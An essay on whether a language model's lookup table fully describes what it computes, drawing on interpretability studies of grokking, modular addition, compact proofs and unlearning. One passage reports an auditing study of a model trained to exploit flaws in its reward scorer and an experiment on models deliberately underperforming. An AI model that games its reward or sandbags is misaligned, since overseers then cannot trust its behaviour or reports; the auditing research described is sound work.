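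Answering a factual question can involve more than retrieval. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers basketball, but it declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Anthropic's researchers found features that promote declining by default, and others that suppress them when a name is familiar. When they strengthened the features for known answers, the model gave Batkin a sport, apparently at random. The link between Jordan and basketball could be a stored fact, but whether the model uses a stored fact depends on a more general pattern. The interventions had to be quite strong to work, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

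I think Beckmann and Queloz ask the better question, because the retrieval hypothesis may be true when a model recites a famous speech but false when the same model adds two numbers. An average over all tasks would hide that difference.

### Whether patterns depend on the observer

A common objection is that people find patterns because they are looking for them. Nguyen chose which rules to test, and Nikankin and colleagues chose which heuristics to look for, which they acknowledge as a limitation because researchers may impose human categories on a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that explanations always depend partly on the interpreter's concepts and aims. For example, someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

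Researchers decide which patterns to look for, such as units that respond to results between 150 and 180, and how many exceptions to allow. But whether such units exist, and whether switching them off harms subtractions with results in that range more than other problems, depends on the model. If the researchers had only imagined the heuristics, switching off the units assigned to them would have affected all problems about equally. Also, 9% of units fitted none of the categories, which suggests that the sorting program did not find a pattern in everything.

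A more technical worry is that the length of a description depends on the language we use. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for any picture they like, however noisy. But anyone else would need a dictionary to read it, and the dictionary counts towards the length. For two general-purpose languages, the difference in length is never more than the size of a fixed dictionary between them. That dictionary could easily cancel the saving for the parity table, which has only eight rows, but it would make almost no difference for the 20-digit version, which has a million.

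Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no fact about which is the right one. So it would be better to speak of *a* right account, for a stated range of inputs and amount of error. Proponents of this view would then be conceding that listing a model's learned patterns needn't lead to one final description of what it computes.

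A pattern can also be real by Dennett's test even if no human could grasp it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it and nobody can translate it into human terms. They say that interpretability research depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, which they conjecture but don't argue for. If they are wrong, an accurate account of a model's patterns could be no more useful to us than the weights.

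### When outputs are enough

Some claims about patterns concern only which outputs go with which inputs, and we can test these without looking inside the model. We can decide between the parity rule and "write the opposite of the middle digit" by running the two-token model on the remaining windows. Nguyen's percentages come entirely from comparing outputs with training data. Cunningham's prediction about rare tasks is also about outputs, although testing it requires some knowledge of the training data.

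Other claims concern how a model gets its outputs. A model could answer 95 to 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, or by recalling that particular sum. Its mistakes may provide clues, but different methods can lead to the same mistake. An error in the rough estimate might give 85 or 105, with the right last digit, but a slip in carrying could also give 85. Asking the model doesn't settle which method it used, because its reply is another output. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked how it did the sum, describes the standard method of carrying the 1, but researchers found a different method inside the model.

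Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful to a model if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Nikankin and colleagues' figure of 0.96 measures only behavioural faithfulness, because it concerns the scores of the final answers. Their experiments with switching off units provide some evidence about the intermediate steps, but do not predict the activations at each layer.

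Outputs can also be insufficient because there are too many inputs to test. We could check a claim about all sums of two numbers below 1,000 by running the model a million times, but we can't run it on every text that fits in a context window. Testing outputs can therefore only support a claim about all such texts.

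## Whether the size of the table counts against it

A complete table for Pythia-12b would have about 10⁹⁶³⁵ rows, far more than the observable universe could hold. This is very strong evidence that the model doesn't work by looking up its outputs in such a table. It is much weaker evidence that the table misdescribes what the model computes, because people disagree in the same way about tables with 100 rows.

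### A table that holds a conversation

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued, from a theorem in logic, that no computer could simulate a human mathematician. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies with a lookup table. People usually decide quickly that the person they are talking to is conscious, so he assumes a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits exchanged before they decide. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would do next in each. Almost all of the conversations would be nonsense, but the table would be finite, so a program that uses it exists in the mathematical sense. Aaronson concludes that any argument that a program cannot pass as human must mention the time or memory the program would need.

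Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table must list, so its size grows exponentially with their length. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have claimed instead that every program that passes as human needs exponentially growing resources, so the table is essentially the best anyone can do. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of a proof, since mathematicians can't yet prove even that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. A program of ordinary size that could keep up a sensible conversation of any length would be evidence against the claim, and current language models come fairly close.

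### Growth rates and a fixed window

Complexity theory describes how resources grow as inputs get longer without limit. A model with a fixed window has a longest input, and its table has one fixed size, so it isn't obvious that we can learn anything about it from growth rates.

Aaronson raises this worry about conversations. He says it may not make sense to extend the test to conversations of any length, because the test is defined in terms of people, who can only converse for a limited time. To the extent that it does make sense, he wants to know whether the resources grow exponentially with the length of the conversation or only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square.

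Neither answer gives a growth rate for a single model with a fixed window, so we have to judge its table by its actual size. Aaronson also uses actual numbers. He calls a program efficient if its running time, memory and length are modest enough that a system with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses could plausibly run it. Pythia's table fails that test by thousands of orders of magnitude.

Growth rates are still useful for comparing models with different windows. If developers doubled Pythia's window from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the table would grow from about 10⁹⁶³⁵ rows to about 10¹⁹²⁷¹. The arithmetic for a full window would increase at most about fourfold, because the number of pairs of tokens that can affect each other would quadruple. The number of weights would hardly change.

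### How long a memorising machine could talk

Shieber uses size to answer Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that Block's conversation machine is conceivable and unintelligent, so passing a Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks the machine seems unintelligent because it has memorised its replies, which takes storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's example doesn't apply to a machine that can converse sensibly without that much storage. Shieber therefore needs to show that a test can reveal a general ability, and that a real machine can't get this ability by memorising.

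He explains the first step with a dartboard. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land in a red region, the region probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a judge asks *k* randomly chosen questions and the machine answers more than three-quarters of them well. If it could answer only half of all possible questions well, the probability of doing this well would be less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 140 million for 300.

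The result covers only the set of questions the judge randomly samples from. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, so the questions people ask are a tiny part of the complete table. If a language model does well on randomly chosen exam questions, we can draw conclusions about exam questions of that kind, but not about every row of the table.

For the second step, calculations that accompany Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, put a limit on memorising. At 200 words a minute and a conservative 5 bits per word, speech carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second. A store of *M* bits can therefore last for about

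*t* = log₂(*M*) / 16.7 seconds.

The calculations are generous about *M*. Most of them allow one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across.

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The size of the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| Small enough for a signal to make a round trip in time | 26.9 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

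If the universe were ten times older, and therefore larger, the first figure would rise by only 0.6 seconds. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the last row best.

Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, make the common claim that a lookup takes the same time however large the table is. That is a reasonable approximation for a memory chip, but a signal would take billions of years to cross a store the size of the universe.

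By the same arithmetic, Shieber's universe-sized store could hold Pythia's table, at one bit per row, only for inputs of up to 39 tokens. The table would still be too large if it left out nonsense inputs. A full window holds roughly 1,500 words of English, and at 5 bits per word there are about 2⁷⁵⁰⁰, or 10²²⁵⁸, sensible texts of that length.

### What the weights have room for

A model could perhaps store part of its table, but its weights can't hold more bits than the file that contains them. Pythia's file is 40 gigabytes, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits. An entry that recorded only the most probable next token would take 16 bits, so the weights can hold at most 20 billion entries. That is about one row in 10⁹⁶²⁵, even if the model stored nothing else and needed no space to record which input each entry belonged to.

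So when Pythia continues a new paragraph sensibly, it is almost certainly not looking up a stored row for that exact input. But 20 billion stored cases is still a lot, so the calculation does not rule out the retrieval hypothesis.

A mechanism's small size doesn't show that it works well. Before training, Pythia had random weights, but it took up the same 40 gigabytes and had a table with the same number of rows. Even then it didn't store those rows, yet its output was gibberish. Shieber's argument requires good behaviour as well as a feasible size. Even with both, he claims only to have answered Block, and allows that another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

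### From the mechanism to the computation

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) argues that a huge lookup table computes an answer without really solving the problem. It describes a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 and works out the rest. If she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she could give the answer at once without working anything out. Šekrst and Skansi say that using a table like this feels like cheating.

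Many people will feel that fetching a product isn't multiplying, but that feeling doesn't depend on the table's size. If it is right, it is right about the memory chip with 100 cells too. And if a list of 100 products fully describes what both chips compute, it is hard to see why a longer list would stop being a full description at some length.

The equality circuit's table has only 16 rows and still leaves out which digits the circuit compares, so people who think a computation includes its steps can object even to a small table. People who think the input-output map is the whole computation can agree that no model stores its table, because they don't claim the table is the mechanism.

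Pythia's lookup table is too large to be useful as an explanation. Nobody could write it out, search it for patterns or use it to answer a question that running the model wouldn't answer. But someone who identifies the computation with the map from inputs to outputs can still specify that map by giving the weights.

Aaronson describes a bolder view about minds, which he takes from replies to the philosopher John Searle. On this view, a table that passed the Turing test would not be conscious, but an efficient program with the same outputs would be, because of its efficiency. Aaronson says the view appeals to a complexity theorist's pride, but he takes no position on it. One could hold a similar view about computation, that an efficient program and a table with the same outputs compute different things because one is efficient. That view would need its own argument, since efficiency normally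 describes how well a procedure computes a function.

### Compression

Size matters to explanation because a device usually has to use some regularity to do without a table. For example, an engineer who notices that 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7 can have the memory chip put the smaller digit first and store 55 products instead of 100. If the chip also has rules for multiplying by 0 and by 1, 36 products are enough. Each saving relies on a fact about multiplication. Someone who understood the 36-cell chip would know these facts, while someone with the original list would have to find them.

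Most tables can't be compressed like this. A table that gives a 0 or a 1 for every string of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 rows, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ such tables. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so only a tiny fraction of the tables can have a program that short. The parity table is one of the exceptions. So when a small device reproduces a huge table, the table must have regularities and the device must use some of them.

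Gauvrit and colleagues quote the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's saying that "compression is comprehension", but make a weaker claim themselves. They think minds must compress information because a brain has no room for a table of replies. They also think compression isn't enough to make a mind, since a compressed image file isn't one.

How far a table *can* be compressed is a different question from how a particular device compresses it. The length of the shortest program that reproduces a table depends only on the table. Someone who thinks the map is all a model computes can therefore count the table's regularities as facts about the map. Pythia's size shows that the model uses some of those regularities, but researchers have to look inside it to find out which ones.

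### Proofs about 151 small models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much work such knowledge saves. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check all of them. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

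The team first worked out how the models do this. In the *attention* step, a model takes in information from other tokens, and these models give more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about twelve times as much as 48. The models then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is less reliable for numbers from about 0 to 6, but only about one input in 7,000 contains only numbers that small.

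Gross and colleagues then used this account to prove that each model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Each proof combines a mathematical argument that holds for any network of this design with a calculation on one model's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations in its calculation.

The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This amounts to writing out the complete table for inputs of four numbers and marking each row right or wrong. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

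A much shorter proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Instead of 12, 50, 30, 7, it checks simpler inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. Because of the way attention averages information, a model that gets all the related simpler inputs right must also get the original right. The proof therefore covers 16.8 million inputs without running the model on most of them.

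Even shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends mainly on how large a number is. They group together all numbers well below the largest, and if the model might get any input in the group wrong, they count every input in it as wrong.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 | about 2³⁰ |
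| Check combinations of three numbers | about 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.9531 | about 2¹⁴ |
| Avoid combinations of three | about 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | about 2¹³ |
| The same, without a technique for combining worst cases | about 2²¹ | 0.349 | about 2¹³ |

The models' accuracy is the same in every row. A guarantee of 0.702 means the proof rules out an accuracy below 70.2%, although the models get 99.92% right. The difference comes from the assumptions needed for the parts that the short proof doesn't cover.

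The last row shows how much these assumptions matter. A proof can find the worst case for two parts of a model separately and add the results. But one part may be at its worst only when the largest number is 60, and the other only when it is 5, so the two worst cases can't happen together and the sum is too pessimistic. The technique that the last proof lacks removes much of this excess and roughly doubles the guarantee, with almost no extra computation.

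The column of unexplained numbers gives the team's estimate of how many separate values someone would still have to look up after accepting the proof's assumptions. Running every input leaves about 2³⁰, the number of entries in the table (64⁴ rows with 64 outputs each). The third proof leaves about 8,200, so by this measure its explanation improves greatly on the table but barely on the model's 8,320 weights.

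By Gross and colleagues' formulas, adding a fifth number would make the proof that runs every input about 80 times as long, and the proof with combinations of three about 1.6 times as long. They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could run every case. For models that read thousands of tokens, a proof that covers all inputs has to use some structure inside the model.

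Across 102 kinds of proof, the team found that shorter proofs tended to use more knowledge of the mechanism and to give weaker guarantees. A more accurate account of the mechanism tended to strengthen the guarantees. Proofs that relied on the simple pattern of attention generally gave higher guarantees for models that followed it more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. The relation was loose, accounting for about 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

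The method works poorly when small errors have no usable pattern. A model calculates attention by multiplying several grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues could replace the product of these grids with a simple approximation and lose very little. But when they approximated each grid separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. The errors don't build up like this in the actual models, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases none exists.

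If they are right, a large model may do well partly for reasons that nobody can state briefly, and the shortest complete account of it could be nearly as long as its weights. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating how errors typically combine. They also failed to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and their models have a single layer and lack components found in ordinary language models. The experiment shows that knowing a mechanism can replace millions of rows in a very simple case, but it gives much less reason to expect a short proof for a model like Pythia.

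### Hoel's argument from equivalent tables

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) uses equivalent lookup tables to argue that no scientifically useful theory of consciousness can count current language models as conscious. His reason is that the models are too close to systems that look up their outputs.

His argument starts from how scientists test such a theory. They compare what the theory predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from its behaviour. Suppose they replace the system with one that works differently but produces the same outputs. Their inference stays the same, so if the theory's prediction changes, the two no longer match, and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction depends only on the outputs, it can never differ from the inference, so no test could refute the theory. Hoel calls such a theory *trivial*.

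Hoel then argues that a lookup table has only its outputs on which to base a theory of consciousness, so only a trivial theory could imply that a table is conscious. He connects tables with language models through a network with a single hidden layer. If it is wide enough, such a network can match a language model's outputs as closely as anyone likes, and a table can match the network's. The outputs therefore stay the same across the three systems, even when other properties differ. Hoel concludes that a theory based on a property that differs among them is false, and that a theory based only on outputs is trivial.

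Compression is one of these properties. Hoel starts with a network that has one hidden unit for every possible input, which is a table in another form, and replaces it with narrower networks that have the same outputs. He thinks the only relevant difference between the networks is how compressed they are, so compression can't be what makes a system conscious.

Hoel also makes the argument without a table. Every computable function has a shortest program, which depends only on the function. If a theory makes different predictions for a model and for the shortest program with the same outputs, replacing one with the other refutes the theory. If it always makes the same prediction for both, he says the model's own program is irrelevant to the theory, which is therefore trivial.

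julianrdcosta objects that nobody could build the table. Data centres on every planet in the galaxy would fall short by a factor of about 10⁹⁵⁹⁹. Hoel's test requires scientists to infer something from the table's behaviour, and julianrdcosta says that a table nobody can build has no behaviour to observe. The post also notes that Hoel makes an allowance for people, whose equivalent tables might turn out to be ill-defined or impossible to construct. And it draws the same conclusion as Shieber: if a real machine behaves like a modern language model, it must have some internal structure, because the table wouldn't fit.

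An unsigned response under the post is probably by Hoel, since its writer speaks as the paper's author. The writer says that the paper never required anyone to build the substitutes, and argues that if someone could define a machine that would refute general relativity, physicists wouldn't ignore it just because it was too big to build. The writer also says that the table is only an extreme example, and that the single-layer network or the shortest program would work just as well.

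The response is right that we don't have to build the table to know its outputs. Each row contains the model's output for one input, so we can find any row's contents by running the model on that input. julianrdcosta's claim that there would be nothing to compare is therefore too strong.

But the paper does use construction to explain why its argument applies more strongly to language models than to people, calling the substitutes for models "well-defined and constructible". This contrast holds mathematically, since there is a known procedure for writing out a model's table and no known procedure for writing out a person's. No machine could finish the procedure, though, so the contrast disappears if "constructible" means that the table could be built in practice.

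The comparison with general relativity would work better if the table were merely impractical to build. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits, while Pythia's table would need about 10⁹⁶⁴². If the estimate is right, the table is physically impossible. A physically impossible machine can still refute a definition, which is all that Block needs his machine to do. It is much less clear that a theory about which physical systems are conscious must be right about a system that could never exist.

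The other substitutes help Hoel to different degrees. The mathematical result about single-layer networks guarantees that a wide enough network exists, but not that it is small enough to build, and his own example has as many hidden units as the table has rows. The shortest program can't be longer than the model's own program and weights, so it would fit on a laptop, although there is no general method for finding it. The objection about size therefore doesn't answer that version of the argument. However, Hoel dismisses the table because it is static and has no internal complexity, and a program that short would have to do a lot of computation to reproduce Pythia's outputs.

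## What weights predict that a table does not

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on untried inputs, so the weights can help predict rows missing from a sampled table. A complete table already contains every current output, so the weights can only add other kinds of facts, such as how the outputs would change after more training or after someone altered one hidden unit. Experiments showing that weights help predict missing rows often don't show that they add anything to a complete table.

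### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a convenient test case because its complete table is small enough to write out. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The table has one row for each pair of numbers, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 rows.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly while doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This is the "grokking" that Beckmann and Queloz cite against the idea that models only memorise. (A researcher first noticed it after forgetting to stop a training run before a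 holiday.)

The team worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Later parts of the network combine the values for *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*
sin(*u* + *v*) = sin *u* cos *v* + cos *u* sin *v*.

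This gives the position of *a* + *b* on the circle. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because they simply go round again. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other.

A single circle leaves little room for error, since the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

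Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 respond mostly to just one of the five frequencies. The team also used waves at those frequencies to rebuild the grid of weights that connects hidden units to answers, with an error of less than 0.55%. According to the account, only ten patterns of activity in the hidden units should matter, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Removing everything except those ten cut the network's *loss* (a penalty for giving right answers too little probability) in half. Removing only those ten made the network do worse than giving every answer the same probability.

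Suppose someone has seen only the network's answers to the training pairs. All of them are correct, but they would be whether the network adds or has memorised 3,800 answers, and the same network did both at different times. The account of the weights favours addition, and so predicts about 8,900 answers that the person has not seen. With so few pairs, though, one could also get those answers by running the network.

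The account adds less when the table is complete. Each row contains a probability for each of the 113 answers, and the network's scores, which the probabilities reflect, vary in the same regular waves. Nanda and colleagues found only 20 significant wave components in the scores, all from the five frequencies. A formula based on those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation. A mathematician could therefore discover the frequencies and much of the formula from the table alone. But the table doesn't show that the hidden units contain sines and cosines, or what happens when someone removes them.

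### A procedure that forms before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues then examined the network at earlier points in training. They kept only the five frequencies in the network's scores and calculated the loss. Separately, they removed those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training pairs, to see how far the network could still rely on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about step 9,400, removing those frequencies hurt performance more and more, and the scores that used only those frequencies improved. The network's ordinary performance hardly changed on either set of pairs during this time. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, and its performance on the other pairs jumped only then. The adding procedure had been forming for thousands of steps before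 it showed in the accuracy.

The gradual change is visible in the outputs as well as the weights, because both measures use only the network's output scores. Anyone who had the complete table for each point in training and knew which frequencies to look for could have calculated them. People who tracked accuracy missed the change because accuracy leaves out most of what is in the table.

They would have needed to know the frequencies, though, and Nanda and colleagues got those from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions. The study therefore explains the jump in hindsight, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when it would happen.

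Some of their findings do require the weights. Training included *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The adding procedure needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the procedure was forming and more sharply when the memorised answers disappeared. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar rule never switched from memorised answers to the procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Liu and colleagues could also cause or prevent this switch by controlling the size of the starting weights.

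The same review describes a more demanding test by Varma and colleagues (2023), who proposed that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and that weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. From this they predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and then found both. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops at partial accuracy. They predicted these changes in outputs from a general account of what happens inside a network, not from reading the weights of a particular one.

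### The clock and the pizza

Two trained networks with identical complete tables but different procedures would be a good example for people who think a computation includes its steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found something close to this in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks to add modulo 59, which gives a table of 3,481 rows. Some networks used the trigonometric procedure, which the paper calls the Clock, and others used a different one, the Pizza.

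The Pizza procedure also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add to 4 in clock arithmetic, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The procedure gets its name because these lines divide the circle into slices.

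The procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair whose midpoint is near the centre of one circle usually has a midpoint further out on another.

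Small differences in design can determine which procedure a network learns. The Clock has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which the attention step makes possible. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. In the main comparison, a network with ordinary attention learned the Clock, while one with fixed attention learned the Pizza.

The two procedures favour the same answers but give them different scores. For a circle with spacing *k*, they are

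Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)
Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With *k* = 1, the factor is 1 for 10 + 10 and about 0.03 for 30 + 1, so this circle contributes almost nothing to the second sum.

Zhong and colleagues built one of their tests on this difference. It uses only outputs and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are the same distance apart. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Another test requires access to the network's internals, because it checks whether small changes to the stored values of *a* and *b* affect the scores in the same way. The match was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network. When the tests disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat the output test as the better sign of a Pizza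 network.

If a table lists only the top answer for each pair, the Clock and Pizza networks implement one function with two algorithms. But a complete table contains the whole distribution, and their distributions differ, so someone who identifies computation with the input-output map can say that the networks compute different things. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a complete table leaves out the choice between Clock and Pizza.

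Fitting formulas to outputs can also mislead. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock formula might have accepted it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) further complicates the contrast by arguing that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

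### A search for a hidden objective

For large language models, the difference between having the weights and having a sampled table matters in practice. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

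The result can't show that the weights made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. Documents that describe the flaws could reveal the objective to someone who never examines an activation. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck. A fairer comparison would need one team with the weights but not the data, and another with the data but not the weights. A 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, mentioned in *AuditBench*, is also evidence about sampled tables. In that experiment, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

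The fourth team had only a small part of the complete table when it failed. If the model exploits the flaws in some of its replies, the table contains those replies, and a team that could search every row would have found them. That team might still not have recognised an objective behind the replies, because doing so requires seeing a pattern across them.

### One training step from the same table

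To show that weights add something to the complete table, we need two networks that agree on every input and still differ in some other way. Two parameters are enough. Let a network take a number *x* and output

*f*(*x*) = *a* · ReLU(*wx*),

where *a* and *w* are its weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If *w* is positive, the output for any positive *x* is *awx*, a straight line with slope *aw*, and for negative *x* it is 0.

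Let the first network have *a* = 1 and *w* = 1, and the second *a* = 10 and *w* = 0.1. Both slopes are 1, so the two networks give the same output for every *x*.

Now train each network for one step on the same example, a positive input *x* with a target output *t*. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change would reduce the error. Take the error to be half the squared difference between output and target, and define

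*g* = (*t* − *f*(*x*)) · *x*.

This number says how quickly the error falls as the slope increases. It is the same for both networks, because they have the same output. Let η be the step size, a small number that the engineer chooses. A step then replaces *a* with *a* + η*gw*, and *w* with *w* + η*ga*. The new slope is

(*a* + η*gw*)(*w* + η*ga*) = *aw* + η*g*(*a*² + *w*²) + η²*g*²*aw*.

The first and last terms are the same for both networks because *aw* = 1 in each, but the middle term is 2η*g* for the first network and 100.01η*g* for the second. The same step therefore changes the second network's slope about fifty times as much. With *x* = 1, a target of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the first network's output moves from 1 to about 1.002, and the second's moves from 1 to about 1.100.

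The complete table therefore doesn't determine how a network will respond to training. The table, the example and the step size are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can give both answers.

This rescaling, which also leaves the equality network's table unchanged, works in larger networks too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes it for any hidden unit with this kind of activation. *ARO* (2026) notes that training steps can vary dramatically between weights that are equivalent in this way. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) describes a method that exploits this variation by moving a network to different weights with the same loss, from which training goes faster.

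The table doesn't determine the result of merging networks either. Some engineers merge networks by averaging their weights. Averaging the two networks above gives *a* = 5.5 and *w* = 0.55, so the merged network has a slope of 3.025, although both originals have a slope of 1. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the same problem in larger networks, where equivalent models can have their hidden units in different orders.

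One objection is that the example depends on an arbitrary choice of units. This is partly right, because the difference comes from the weights and the training rule together. *Path-SGD* (2015) introduces a training rule that rescaling doesn't affect. In this example, it divides each weight's step by the square of the other weight, and both slopes then become 1 + 2η*g* + η²*g*². But engineers commonly use rules that rescaling does affect, and the proof for Path-SGD covers only rescaling, though networks with the same table can differ in other ways.

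### Matching outputs in larger networks

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested something similar with language models of 100 million weights. They were studying *unlearning*, which means removing a particular ability from a trained model. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token distributions on both languages, until the measured divergence was close to zero. They did the same with a model that started from random weights.

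All three models now behaved like one that had never seen Korean. The team then trained each on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the model that had started from random weights learned at about the same rate as the oracle. The team found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division instead of Korean, and at every learning rate they tried.

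The outputs the team compared therefore didn't predict how the models would learn. This evidence is weaker than the two-parameter proof in one respect, because the team measured the match on samples of text, and it was close rather than exact. The complete tables may have differed on text the team didn't test, or by amounts too small to notice, and those differences could in principle have identified the bilingual model. But Lee and colleagues show that the effect is large in real language models and matters in practice, since a developer who checks only a model's answers may believe a dangerous ability is gone when a little training would bring it back.

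In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare networks whose complete tables each fit in a single picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The team gave a second network of the same design random weights and trained it to draw the same skull, and the two pictures are effectively identical.

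The team then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights altered the skull in orderly ways, such as making the mouth taller or one eye wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples in their paper to show each network at its best, but they also published the full set. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as two representations that are equivalent in what we observe but differ when we intervene.

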